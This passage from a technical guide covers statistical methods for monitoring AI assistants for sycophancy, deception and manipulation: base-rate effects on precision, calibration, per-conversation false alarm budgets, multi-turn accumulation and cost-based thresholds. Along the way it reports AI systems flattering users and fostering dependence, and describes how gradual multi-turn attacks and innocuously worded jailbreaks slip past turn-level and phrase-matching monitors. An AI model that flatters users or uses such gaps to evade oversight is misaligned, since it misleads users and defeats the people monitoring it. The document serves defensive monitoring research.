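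For rare failures, an operator will seldom have enough labeled cases to do this for every turn. Grouping the turns, for example into 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 onward, would at least show whether the scores are too low late in long conversations. If the operator then fits a separate correction to each group, the ranking within each group stays the same, but the ranking between turns from different groups can change. This can raise or lower AUROC across the whole conversation, so the operator should measure it again.

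## Base rates and the share of alarms that are real

Failures are usually much rarer in live traffic than in test sets. An operator can use the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate b to calculate how much this lowers precision.

Suppose the monitor watches N conversations. The assistant fails in bN of them, and the monitor flags rbN of those. It also flags f(1 − b)N of the conversations in which nothing goes wrong. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N and leaves

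precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)].

The survival-analysis monitor by Li and colleagues had a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 19%, both per conversation. The table applies the formula to 10,000 conversations at three base rates, the first taken from their test set.

| Conversations that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63% | 4,788 | 703 | 87% |
| 1% | 76 | 1,881 | 4% |
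| 0.1% | 8 | 1,898 | 0.4% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the last two rows. Precision drops because there are fewer real failures to find.

It's often easier to work with odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

odds after an alarm = (r / f) × b / (1 − b).

For this monitor, r/f is 4, so an alarm quadruples the odds that a conversation fails. If 1% of conversations fail, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99, which is a probability of about 4%, as in the table.

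### How low the false positive rate has to be

For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor has to raise as many real alarms as false ones, so rb = f(1 − b) and

f = rb / (1 − b).

For at least half of alarms to be real at 76% recall, the false positive rate can be at most 0.77% if 1% of conversations fail, and 0.076% if 0.1% do. The monitor's rate is 19%, about 25 and 250 times these limits. Reducing false positives would help more than improving recall. At a 1% base rate, halving the false positive rate would raise precision from 3.9% to 7.5%, while catching every failure would raise it only to 5.0%.

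Confirming that a monitor meets such a target also takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms on n harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Confirming a rate below 0.076% would therefore take about 3,900 harmless conversations with no false alarms, far more than the 52 in Li and colleagues' monitoring test.

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) give a similar calculation for defenses against impersonation on voice and video calls. They assume 100,000 interactions and a defense that stops 90% of attacks.

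| Attacks as a share of interactions | Harmless interactions left alone | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, a defense has to cut its false positive rate tenfold to keep about the same precision. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. They also point out that a benchmark with deliberately difficult harmless cases can make precision look worse than it would be on ordinary traffic, so precision measured on a test set can be too high or too low.

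*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which contain traces of two break-ins, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about them by then.

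The base rate in that example is per record. The formula works only if the base rate and the false positive rate use the same unit, whether records, turns or conversations.

### What is known about real base rates

The large studies of live traffic measure behaviors related to capitulation, deception and manipulation, but none uses quite the definitions given here. The most detailed, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential for each of these three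 effects in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe potential for distorting a person's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of traffic. Claude most often distorted people's view of reality by validating what they already believed, which is close to capitulation.

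These are rates of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had followed, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of harm from distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and from distorted actions in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

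Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has newer figures for sycophancy, from a sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, about 6% of the conversations were requests for personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of those, and the rate was much higher for some topics.

The last column of the table shows the precision a monitor would have in each setting if its recall stayed at 76% and its false positive rate at 19%.

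| Behavior | Conversations | Base rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe reality distortion potential | All topics | 0.076% | 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind | Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% | 26% |
| Sycophancy | All personal guidance | 9% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | Guidance on relationships | 25% | 57% |
| Sycophancy | Guidance on spirituality | 38% | 71% |

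This range comes partly from the choice of conversations and partly from the definition of failure. People ask for guidance in 6% of conversations, and 9% of those contain sycophancy. That comes to about 0.5% of all conversations, not counting sycophancy elsewhere, and is already seven times the rate of severe reality distortion potential. An operator therefore has to decide how bad a reply must be to count as a failure before predicting precision.

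OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), has no new rates.

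Failures by the AI must be rarer still, since most replies to people in distress are presumably acceptable. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in ten of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the base rate of failures would be 1 in 100,000 messages, which would make detection about as hard as in Axelsson's problem.

### Correcting a measured rate

These rates all come from automated classifiers, so they include the classifiers' mistakes. If a classifier has recall r and false positive rate f, the share of conversations it flags, m, is

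m = rb + f(1 − b).

Solving for the true base rate gives

b = (m − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models, with r and f estimated from human-labeled cases.

False positives usually matter most when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the classifier's positives false. With 90% recall, the measured share would be 0.19%, almost double the true share.

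The correction requires accurate error rates. Suppose the monitor with 76% recall and a 19% false positive rate flags 20% of live conversations. The formula gives a base rate of (0.20 − 0.19) / (0.76 − 0.19), or 1.8%. But if the true false positive rate is 18%, the result is 3.4%, and if it is 21%, the result is negative. A false positive rate of 19% measured on 52 conversations is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 32%, so this monitor can't be used to estimate a base rate near 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a further problem when recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, because dividing by a denominator close to zero magnifies every error.

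The same uncertainty applies to the 0.076% for Claude. If the classifier caught 80% of severe cases and wrongly rated 0.05% of other conversations as severe, the true rate would be about 0.03%. If it caught 60% and wrongly rated only 0.01%, the true rate would be about 0.11%. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a classifier could meet that standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. They caution against treating their rates as precise, and the narrow confidence intervals cover only sampling error.

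Low recall has the opposite effect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality gate of an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two. If the gate raised no false alarms, its count should be multiplied by 4.5. (With only nine problems, the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 16.)

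In another batch, the gate flagged none of 100 conversations, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Multiplying the number of flags by a correction factor cannot estimate the defect rate when that number is zero. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and failures of a few fixed checks, and did not use the judge model's ratings. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate had passed them all. A monitor that never raises an alarm may not be connected to the signals that should trigger one, so the operator should test it on known failures before concluding that there are none.

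Human review of a sample avoids the classifier's errors, but a random sample of live traffic contains very few failures. Dobi and colleagues get around this by sampling suspicious content more heavily, then giving each item a weight that undoes the oversampling. In production, this increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. (A language model assigns their labels, with human checks, but the sampling method works for human reviewers too.)

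Suppose a monitor gives high scores to 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the other 99,000, so each failure they find counts as 2 in the high-scoring group and 198 in the rest. If they find 40 failures in the high-scoring group and 1 in the rest, the estimate is 80 + 198 = 278 failures, or 0.28%. Most of that estimate comes from a single conversation, so the reviewers should check that conversation's label carefully and probably read more of the low-scoring group.

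### Repairing scores from a balanced training set

A monitor's scores also reflect the wrong base rate if its developers trained it on a balanced set. When failures are rare, developers often keep every failure and randomly discard most of the harmless cases. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), who work on fraud detection, analyze how this undersampling distorts a model's probabilities. Developers can correct the distortion if they know what fraction of the harmless cases they kept.

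Consider all the cases to which the model gives the same score q. If the model is calibrated on the balanced set, there are q failures for every 1 − q harmless cases among them. The original data had 1/k harmless cases for each one the developers kept, so the true ratio is q to (1 − q)/k. The corrected probability is therefore

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q).

Suppose real traffic has one failure for every 99 harmless cases. Balancing the set means keeping one harmless case in 99, so k = 1/99.

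| Score from the balanced set | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

An operator who took the 0.90 at face value would expect nine real failures in ten such alarms and get fewer than one.

The correction adds ln k, here −4.6, to the log-odds of every score. This is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = ln k. If the fitting program uses the probability q as its input instead of the log-odds of q, no choice of a and b reproduces the correction exactly. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (2025) calls the uncorrected predictions severely biased and examines the limitations of Platt scaling as a remedy.

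Developers who build a balanced set from scratch, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with FIBS, have no fraction k to look up. They can use k = b / (1 − b), where b is the estimated base rate in live traffic. An operator who has already recalibrated the monitor on a random sample of that traffic should skip this step, because the fitted scores reflect the base rate.

The method assumes that the failures in the training set resemble live failures and the harmless cases resemble live harmless cases, so that only their proportions differ. Random undersampling satisfies this assumption because chance alone decides which harmless cases stay, but constructed data often violates it. For example, the benign examples for the forecaster by Lin and colleagues include rewritten attacks, so an operator can't learn from a base-rate adjustment how it scores people who ask about recipes, code or homework.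 Finding out requires labeled live conversations, and labels can be slow to arrive or missing altogether.

### When to narrow the monitored traffic

One base rate for a whole service hides large differences between users, products and points in a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable or more dependent on Claude. They also expect rates to differ between companies, because both the models and the people who choose them differ.

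The dangerous moments in a conversation differ by type of failure. Basta and colleagues found that models were most likely to concede when the user first challenged them. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion of a person's view of reality usually got worse as a conversation went on, while distortion of value judgments mostly stayed level. OpenAI notes that a request which looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress.

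The correction for a balanced training set can use a separate base rate for each group. A balanced-set score of 0.90 for sycophancy becomes a 47% probability in personal guidance overall, where the base rate is 9%, and a 75% probability in relationship guidance, where it is 25%. This again assumes that the monitor's scores for sycophantic replies have the same distribution in both groups, and that its scores for harmless replies do too.

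An operator can also stop monitoring the traffic where failures are rarest. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting checks to high-value decisions for this reason. Suppose a service has 10,000 relationship conversations, of which 8% go wrong, and 40,000 software conversations, of which 0.5% do. The example monitor again has 76% recall and a 19% false positive rate.

| Monitored traffic | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
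| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relationships | 608 | 1,748 | 26% |
| Software | 152 | 7,562 | 2% |
| Both | 760 | 9,310 | 8% |

Dropping the software conversations removes 81% of the false alarms but also misses 20% of the failures that would otherwise be caught. This is worthwhile if the failures are about equally harmful, but not if the software failures include an agent deleting a customer's data.

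Monitoring only conversations with a higher base rate improves precision less if the monitor makes more errors on them. In Anthropic's guidance data, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. But a monitor that reacts to angry messages will also raise more false alarms in the conversations with pushback. If its recall stayed the same and its false positive rate rose from 19% to 42%, precision would not improve. The operator therefore has to measure the false positive rate again on the narrower traffic.

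A small random sample of the conversations that the monitor skips is still worth reviewing, because the base rate among skipped conversations can rise unnoticed. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

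## From single turns to whole conversations

A monitor that scores every turn can raise a false alarm at any of them, so a low false positive rate per turn can become a high one per conversation. Suppose each harmless turn has a probability p of triggering an alarm, independently of the others. All n turns pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

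Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for a rate of 5% per turn.

| Harmless turns | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Turns in a real conversation are rarely independent, so a false-alarm rate of p per turn can produce a rate anywhere from p to np per conversation of n turns (or up to 100%, if np is higher). For example, at 5% per turn, 100 harmless conversations of ten turns each produce 50 false alarms. The monitor flags 50 conversations if each false alarm falls in a different one, but only five if the false alarms fill every turn of five conversations. If turns were independent, the monitor would flag about 40.

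False alarms are likely to cluster, because whatever triggers them often lasts for more than one turn. A user writing a crime novel, for example, will probably still be writing it in the next message. Even so, false alarms can add up quickly. Halting an agent whenever Raghav's probe raised an alarm would have stopped most of the harmless episodes.

Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a five-turn conversation has a 5% chance of at least one, and a 50-turn conversation has a 39% chance. A single average rate for the whole service would hide how often the monitor interrupts the service's heaviest users.

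Checking for several behaviors raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking several turns does. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested seven detectors that look for fraud in payments by AI agents. Setting each detector to a 10% false positive rate produced a 47% review rate. Seven independent detectors would produce 52%, so their alarms apparently overlapped only a little. When Srivastava and Paul instead set one threshold on the combined score, it flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of honest sessions in three replications, within the 10% they had allowed. A conversation monitor with separate alarms for capitulation, deception and manipulation, each with a 5% false positive rate per turn, has 30 chances to raise a false alarm in ten turns. If those chances were independent, 79% of harmless conversations would have at least one false alarm.

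### A false alarm budget for the whole conversation

An operator who will accept false alarms in 5% of ten-turn conversations can set the per-turn rate to 5%/10, or 0.5%. The chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is never more than the sum of the per-turn rates, so this works however the alarms depend on one another. But if alarms cluster in the same conversations, the threshold is stricter than it needs to be, and the monitor misses failures it could have caught. It's better to measure the share of harmless conversations with at least one alarm and adjust the threshold until that share is acceptable. Methods such as the one Schirmer and colleagues use can also certify a threshold for whole output sequences.

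Such a budget can be very hard to work within. In one of Gao's tests, an AI agent made ten attempts at each task after reading a planted malicious instruction. A probe on its activations ranked single attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.92. But when Gao set the threshold to allow false alarms on safe attempts in at most 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attempt went wrong.

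Alfano and colleagues had more success with their cyber-misuse probe, which detects harmful requests and harmful assistance in long agent sessions, or traces. A judge model divided each trace into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. Alfano and colleagues first used the false positive rate per chunk to choose separate thresholds for requests and assistance, because harmless requests and harmless replies typically get different scores. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless validation traces contained a chunk above its threshold.

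On the test set, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless traces and 94.1% of harmful ones. It flagged only 0.8% of the chunks in harmless traces. The average test trace had about 19 scored chunks, so independent alarms would have reached roughly 14% of harmless traces. (This is only approximate, since traces vary in length.)

A per-turn rate meant to predict interruptions to innocent users has to come from wholly harmless conversations. Over the whole test set, the probe flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, and putting that figure into the formula predicts false alarms in almost 90% of harmless traces. The 10.8% figure is so high because the probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful traces, many of which looked harmful when the researchers read them.

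The probe caught 94.1% of harmful traces, but in 34% of harmful traces it had raised no alarm by the end of the first harmful chunk. It flagged most of these later. Probes trained on a label for each chunk were much better at locating the harm than those trained on one label per trace, but slightly worse at identifying which traces contained any. An operator who wants to stop a reply needs the chunk labels, but one who only reviews finished sessions may not.

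### Conversations that fail without a bad turn

Stricter thresholds increase the risk of the opposite error, missing a harmful conversation because each turn looks acceptable. A user might ask an assistant for a woman's job title, then her office, then her working hours, then where she parks. Each answer could be harmless, but together they would help a stalker.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. Let g(t) be the risk score of turn t read alone, with threshold τ. Let G(t) be a score that also uses the earlier turns, with threshold θ. A conversation shows accumulation if

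- it violates a policy as a whole;
- the highest g(t) is below τ;
- the highest G(t) is at least θ, for some choice of G.

Under this definition, accumulation depends on the monitor as well as the conversation. A conversation can stop counting as a case of accumulation if the turn score improves or τ is lowered. The last condition is also weak, because a G that flags every conversation satisfies it. Only a test that includes harmless conversations can show whether a history-based score is useful.

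Mishra and colleagues compute three signals at each turn. Semantic drift is the cosine distance between the user's opening purpose and a summary of the conversation so far. Information accumulation measures how much the assistant has disclosed about each person or organization, giving more weight to sensitive facts. It squares the share of attributes disclosed, so knowing five of six attributes counts 25 times as much as knowing one. The compliance gradient measures how quickly refusals and hedges are disappearing, by default over the last six turns.

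The compliance gradient comes closest to measuring capitulation, but it needs a full window of turns after refusals start to decline. Basta and colleagues found that models are most likely to concede at the first challenge, so this signal would often arrive too late.

To test the signals, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations, pairing harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topics. A fixed weighted average of the signals had an AUROC of 0.60. CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes the signals and a few other features turn by turn, reached 0.99. But when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates behind the conversations, CRA-Net fell to 0.83, so it had partly memorized their wording. A version trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.92 on both the original and paraphrased sets. Neither version generalized well to unfamiliar types of attack. Even with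 four types in the training data, the average AUROC on a fifth was about 0.64.

The researchers then used 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. The guard models read the whole transcript. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.996 on the synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on the human-written ones, where Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and the more robust version of CRA-Net scored 0.93. A near-perfect result on synthetic data therefore didn't predict which guard would work on human writing. Thresholds also transferred poorly. The original CRA-Net still ranked conversations well, but with the threshold chosen on synthetic data it caught only 21% of the human-written attacks.

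These tests don't establish how often risk accumulates across turns. None of the comparisons included a guard model run on single turns, so it's unclear how many attacks looked harmless turn by turn. The attacks and ordinary chats also came from different sources, so a detector could partly be recognizing the source.

The attacks come from an older dataset, CoSafe, which has a more obvious flaw. All 750 of its gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 of its other conversations have one, so counting turns classifies them perfectly. The weighted average of the three signals had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this dataset. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with ordinary three-turn chats, the AUROC fell to 0.08, far below chance, because ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did.

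### Ways to combine the turns

Suppose an assistant, in most of its replies to a lonely user, gently encourages the user to rely on it instead of on friends. No reply is alarming by itself. The table shows four ways to combine the turn scores without rereading the text.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
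| Maximum so far | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean so far | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Average of the last three | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the amount by which each score s(t) exceeds a baseline k, and never falls below zero:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + s(t) − k).

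Here k is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, only the cumulative sum raises an alarm, at turn 6. (In practice it needs its own threshold, because it has no upper limit.)

The maximum is best for sudden failures. If the fourth reply scored 0.9 and the other five scored 0.1, the maximum would raise an alarm immediately. The cumulative sum would peak at 0.6, just short of an alarm, and fall to 0.2 by turn 6. An operator can run both rules, but the false alarms from both count against the same budget.

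Averaging the risk scores of all replies hides a single bad one, especially in a long conversation. One reply at 0.9 among 49 at 0.1 gives a mean of 0.12. A moving average covers only recent replies, so it responds to a bad stretch late in a long conversation, but a single reply at 0.9 still raises a three-turn average only to 0.37.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves that a weighted average of turn scores can't exceed the highest one. It proposes starting with the highest score instead and adding 0.45 times the share of suspicious turns, plus bonuses for signs such as several kinds of suspicious wording. A conversation of four turns, each scoring 0.5, then scores 0.95. As the rule is written, though, a conversation consisting of one such turn also scores 0.95, because the share of suspicious turns is still 100%. The rule therefore raises the score when a high proportion of turns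 are suspicious, although Corll intends it to capture persistence over many turns.

In tests on 10,654 conversations, this rule caught 90.8% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.2%. Corll assembled most of those attacks from sentences in the categories that the rule looks for, so the recall is probably optimistic. On two other datasets, whose attacks used innocuous wording, recall was zero because the turn scores came from matching suspicious phrases. Every rule in the table is limited by its turn scores in this way, since none can distinguish two conversations with the same sequence of scores. If each fragment of a dangerous procedure scores 0.05, no rule can separate that conversation from small talk with the same scores.

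### Choosing a baseline for the cumulative sum

The cumulative sum works only if k reflects normal behavior. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks, adds up log-odds instead of raw scores and uses their average in harmless conversations as the baseline. This baseline is a little too low because the sum can't go below zero, so it keeps upward fluctuations but loses some downward ones. If turns are independent, the sum in a harmless conversation grows to roughly 0.8√n standard deviations of a single turn's log-odds after n turns, or about four after 25 turns. Subtracting somewhat more than the harmless average prevents this growth but slows detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of monitoring a stream. It also suggests looking for changes in how each observation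 depends on earlier ones, since a conversation's turns are not independent.

A cumulative sum should have the biggest advantage when change is slow. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) explains that each step of a slow drift can be predictable from the one before, so a statistic with a short memory never crosses its threshold. Its monitor learns normal behavior from separate, healthy runs. Comparing a conversation with its own opening is riskier, because the opening may already be abnormal. In the dialogues studied in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the decline began at turn 1, before any reference period. A cumulative sum developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others detected, within 33 turns, 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one of them and 1 of 18 on the other.

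### Rereading the whole history

A model that rereads the whole conversation at every turn can connect fragments that look harmless on their own, detect that the assistant has reversed itself, or identify a worrying early message as part of a story. It is the only one of these approaches that can detect failures that depend on combining turns when the individual scores are all low.

Rescoring the whole conversation at each turn takes more compute, and long histories may make the scores less accurate. Alfano and colleagues found that detection by both probes and language models declined as the preceding text grew longer, although the later chunks also differed in content. Adding up the scores without correction can also count the same evidence repeatedly. A suspicious message at turn 2 is still in the text at turn 10, so it can raise every score from turn 2 through turn 10, and the sum would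 count it nine times.

### When the average turn is informative

Despite its weaknesses, the mean worked well in the clinical audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues. They had a language model play users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis, mania or depression in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. One judge model scored each turn and another scored the conversation as a whole. The mean turn score correlated with the whole-conversation score at 0.87, so it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in that score.

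The turn judge read only the user's latest message and the reply to it. If a user described a plan to stop taking medication and the chatbot said "that sounds like a good plan" three turns later, nothing the judge read would have shown the problem. The high correlation suggests that such cases didn't dominate this audit, but both judges were Claude models using the same rubric, so they may miss the same problems. The chatbots also differed greatly in how concerning their behavior was, so some of the correlation may come from distinguishing safe chatbots from unsafe ones, which is easier than finding the bad conversations of a single chatbot.

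An average also discards the order of the scores. Turn scores of 2, 2, 8, 8 and 8, 8, 2, 2 have the same average, but only the first conversation still needs someone to step in at the end. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery after a rise. The groups overlap considerably, with a separation score of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect.

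The turn scores were useful for deciding when to intervene. The researchers took the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, a small improvement from changing a single message.

### Harm that builds over weeks

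The audit's conversations lasted at most ten turns. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), written on behalf of a group of clinicians and researchers, argues that the harmful spirals seen in practice often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Even a perfect detector of unsafe messages could miss such a spiral, because a person may use the chatbot compulsively, lose sleep, withdraw from other people and think about little else without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe.

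Morrin also doubts that text alone can reveal a person's condition. Two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. The article therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. It also recommends tracking their sleep and behavior and, with their consent, linking transcripts to health records.

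This argument draws on clinical experience and published cases, and it includes no estimate of how often such harm occurs. The deaths it cites followed months of conversation, but the chatbots had allegedly also given openly dangerous replies. The cases are therefore better evidence that harm can build slowly than that it can build without any unsafe message. Still, lost sleep and isolation are plausible harms that may not appear in a transcript.

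A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation can't track changes over weeks. Tracking them would require a sensitive record of each person's chats, and the chance of a false alarm would grow over far more turns. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day has 600 turns in a month. To keep that person's chance of a false alarm that month below 5%, a monitor with independent errors could raise only about one false alarm per 12,000 harmless turns.

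## Setting the alarm threshold

An operator can set the threshold by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of misses, by capping the false positive rate, by matching the number of alarms to the number reviewers have time to check, or by maximizing the F1 score on a benchmark. These rules can give very different thresholds for the same monitor.

| Rule | What the operator needs | When it fits |
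| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest expected cost | Calibrated probabilities and rough costs | The operator can put a price on both errors |
| Fixed false positive rate | Scores from harmless conversations | The cost of a miss is hard to price, but users will tolerate few interruptions |
| Fixed review capacity | A good ranking | Reviewers' time is the limit |
| Highest F1 | A labeled test set | Comparing models on a benchmark, but rarely live alarms |

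### The cost rule

Suppose a reply has a calibrated failure probability p. An alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, where C_fp is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_fn, where C_fn is the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, an alarm is the cheaper choice when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp,

which rearranges to

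p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator doesn't need to know either one exactly.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives illustrative costs for a language model that drafts customer-service replies and sometimes addresses one to the wrong person. A senior agent takes about 30 seconds to check a flagged draft, at a cost of $0.42, and an error that reaches the customer costs $50. The threshold is 0.42 / 50.42, or about 0.8%. An alarm at that threshold is false about 119 times in 120 but is still just worth raising.

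An operator with uncalibrated scores can try many thresholds on labeled data and keep the one with the lowest expected cost per conversation:

b(1 − r) × C_fn + (1 − b)f × C_fp,

where b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The formula can also show whether a monitor is worth running at all. The table applies Munigety's costs to the survival-analysis monitor by Li and colleagues, which had 76% recall and a 19% false positive rate. The figures are for 1,000 conversations.

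| Conversations that fail | No review | Review after an alarm | Review everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $500 | $199 | $416 |
| 0.1% | $50 | $92 | $420 |

At a 1% base rate, only 4% of this monitor's alarms would be real, but using it would still result in the lowest total loss of the available options. At 0.1%, its false alarms alone would cause greater losses than all the failures it was meant to prevent.

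Munigety estimates that a monitor would cut the cost of 1,000 drafts from $1,000 to $8.96. That figure comes from GPT-2 small, an old model, completing template sentences, a task on which the monitor had a perfect AUROC. The costs are also assumptions, and a false alarm that interrupts a user may cost far more than 30 seconds of an employee's time.

The agent spends 30 seconds on every flagged draft, including those that are wrong, so the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is not quite right here. Elkan warns that people often build contradictory cost tables by measuring different entries from different baselines. Counting the review time for every alarm barely changes the threshold, which becomes 0.42 / 50, or 0.84%. The threshold depends much more on whether the review prevents the harm. If the agent noticed only half of the errors, an alarm on a wrong draft would save $25 on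 average instead of $50, and the threshold would double to 1.7%.

The harm from a wrong decision can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card approvals, refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 in annoyance, while approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount. If the bank also counts the gains from correct decisions, it should refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%. A conversation monitor could similarly use a lower threshold for advice about medication than for trivia.

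### When the cost of a miss is uncertain

Operators can usually estimate what a review costs, but the harm from a manipulative or deceptive reply is much harder to price. If a false alarm still costs $0.42, the threshold is 7.7% when a miss costs $5, 0.8% when it costs $50, and 0.08% when it costs $500.

An operator who thinks a miss is equally likely to cost $5 or $500 should put the average, $252.50, into the formula, because the expected cost of not raising an alarm is proportional to the cost of a miss. This gives a threshold of 0.17%. Averaging the thresholds for $5 and $500 instead would give 3.9%, which is more than twenty times too high.

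This uncertainty also affects the choice between monitors. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that common performance measures contain assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. Accuracy treats false alarms and missed detections as equally bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The Brier score averages the losses over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighting them equally. For the operator above, 92% of that weight would fall on thresholds higher than any the operator would use. The paper therefore proposes versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range of thresholds.

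### The cost assumption in F1

The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

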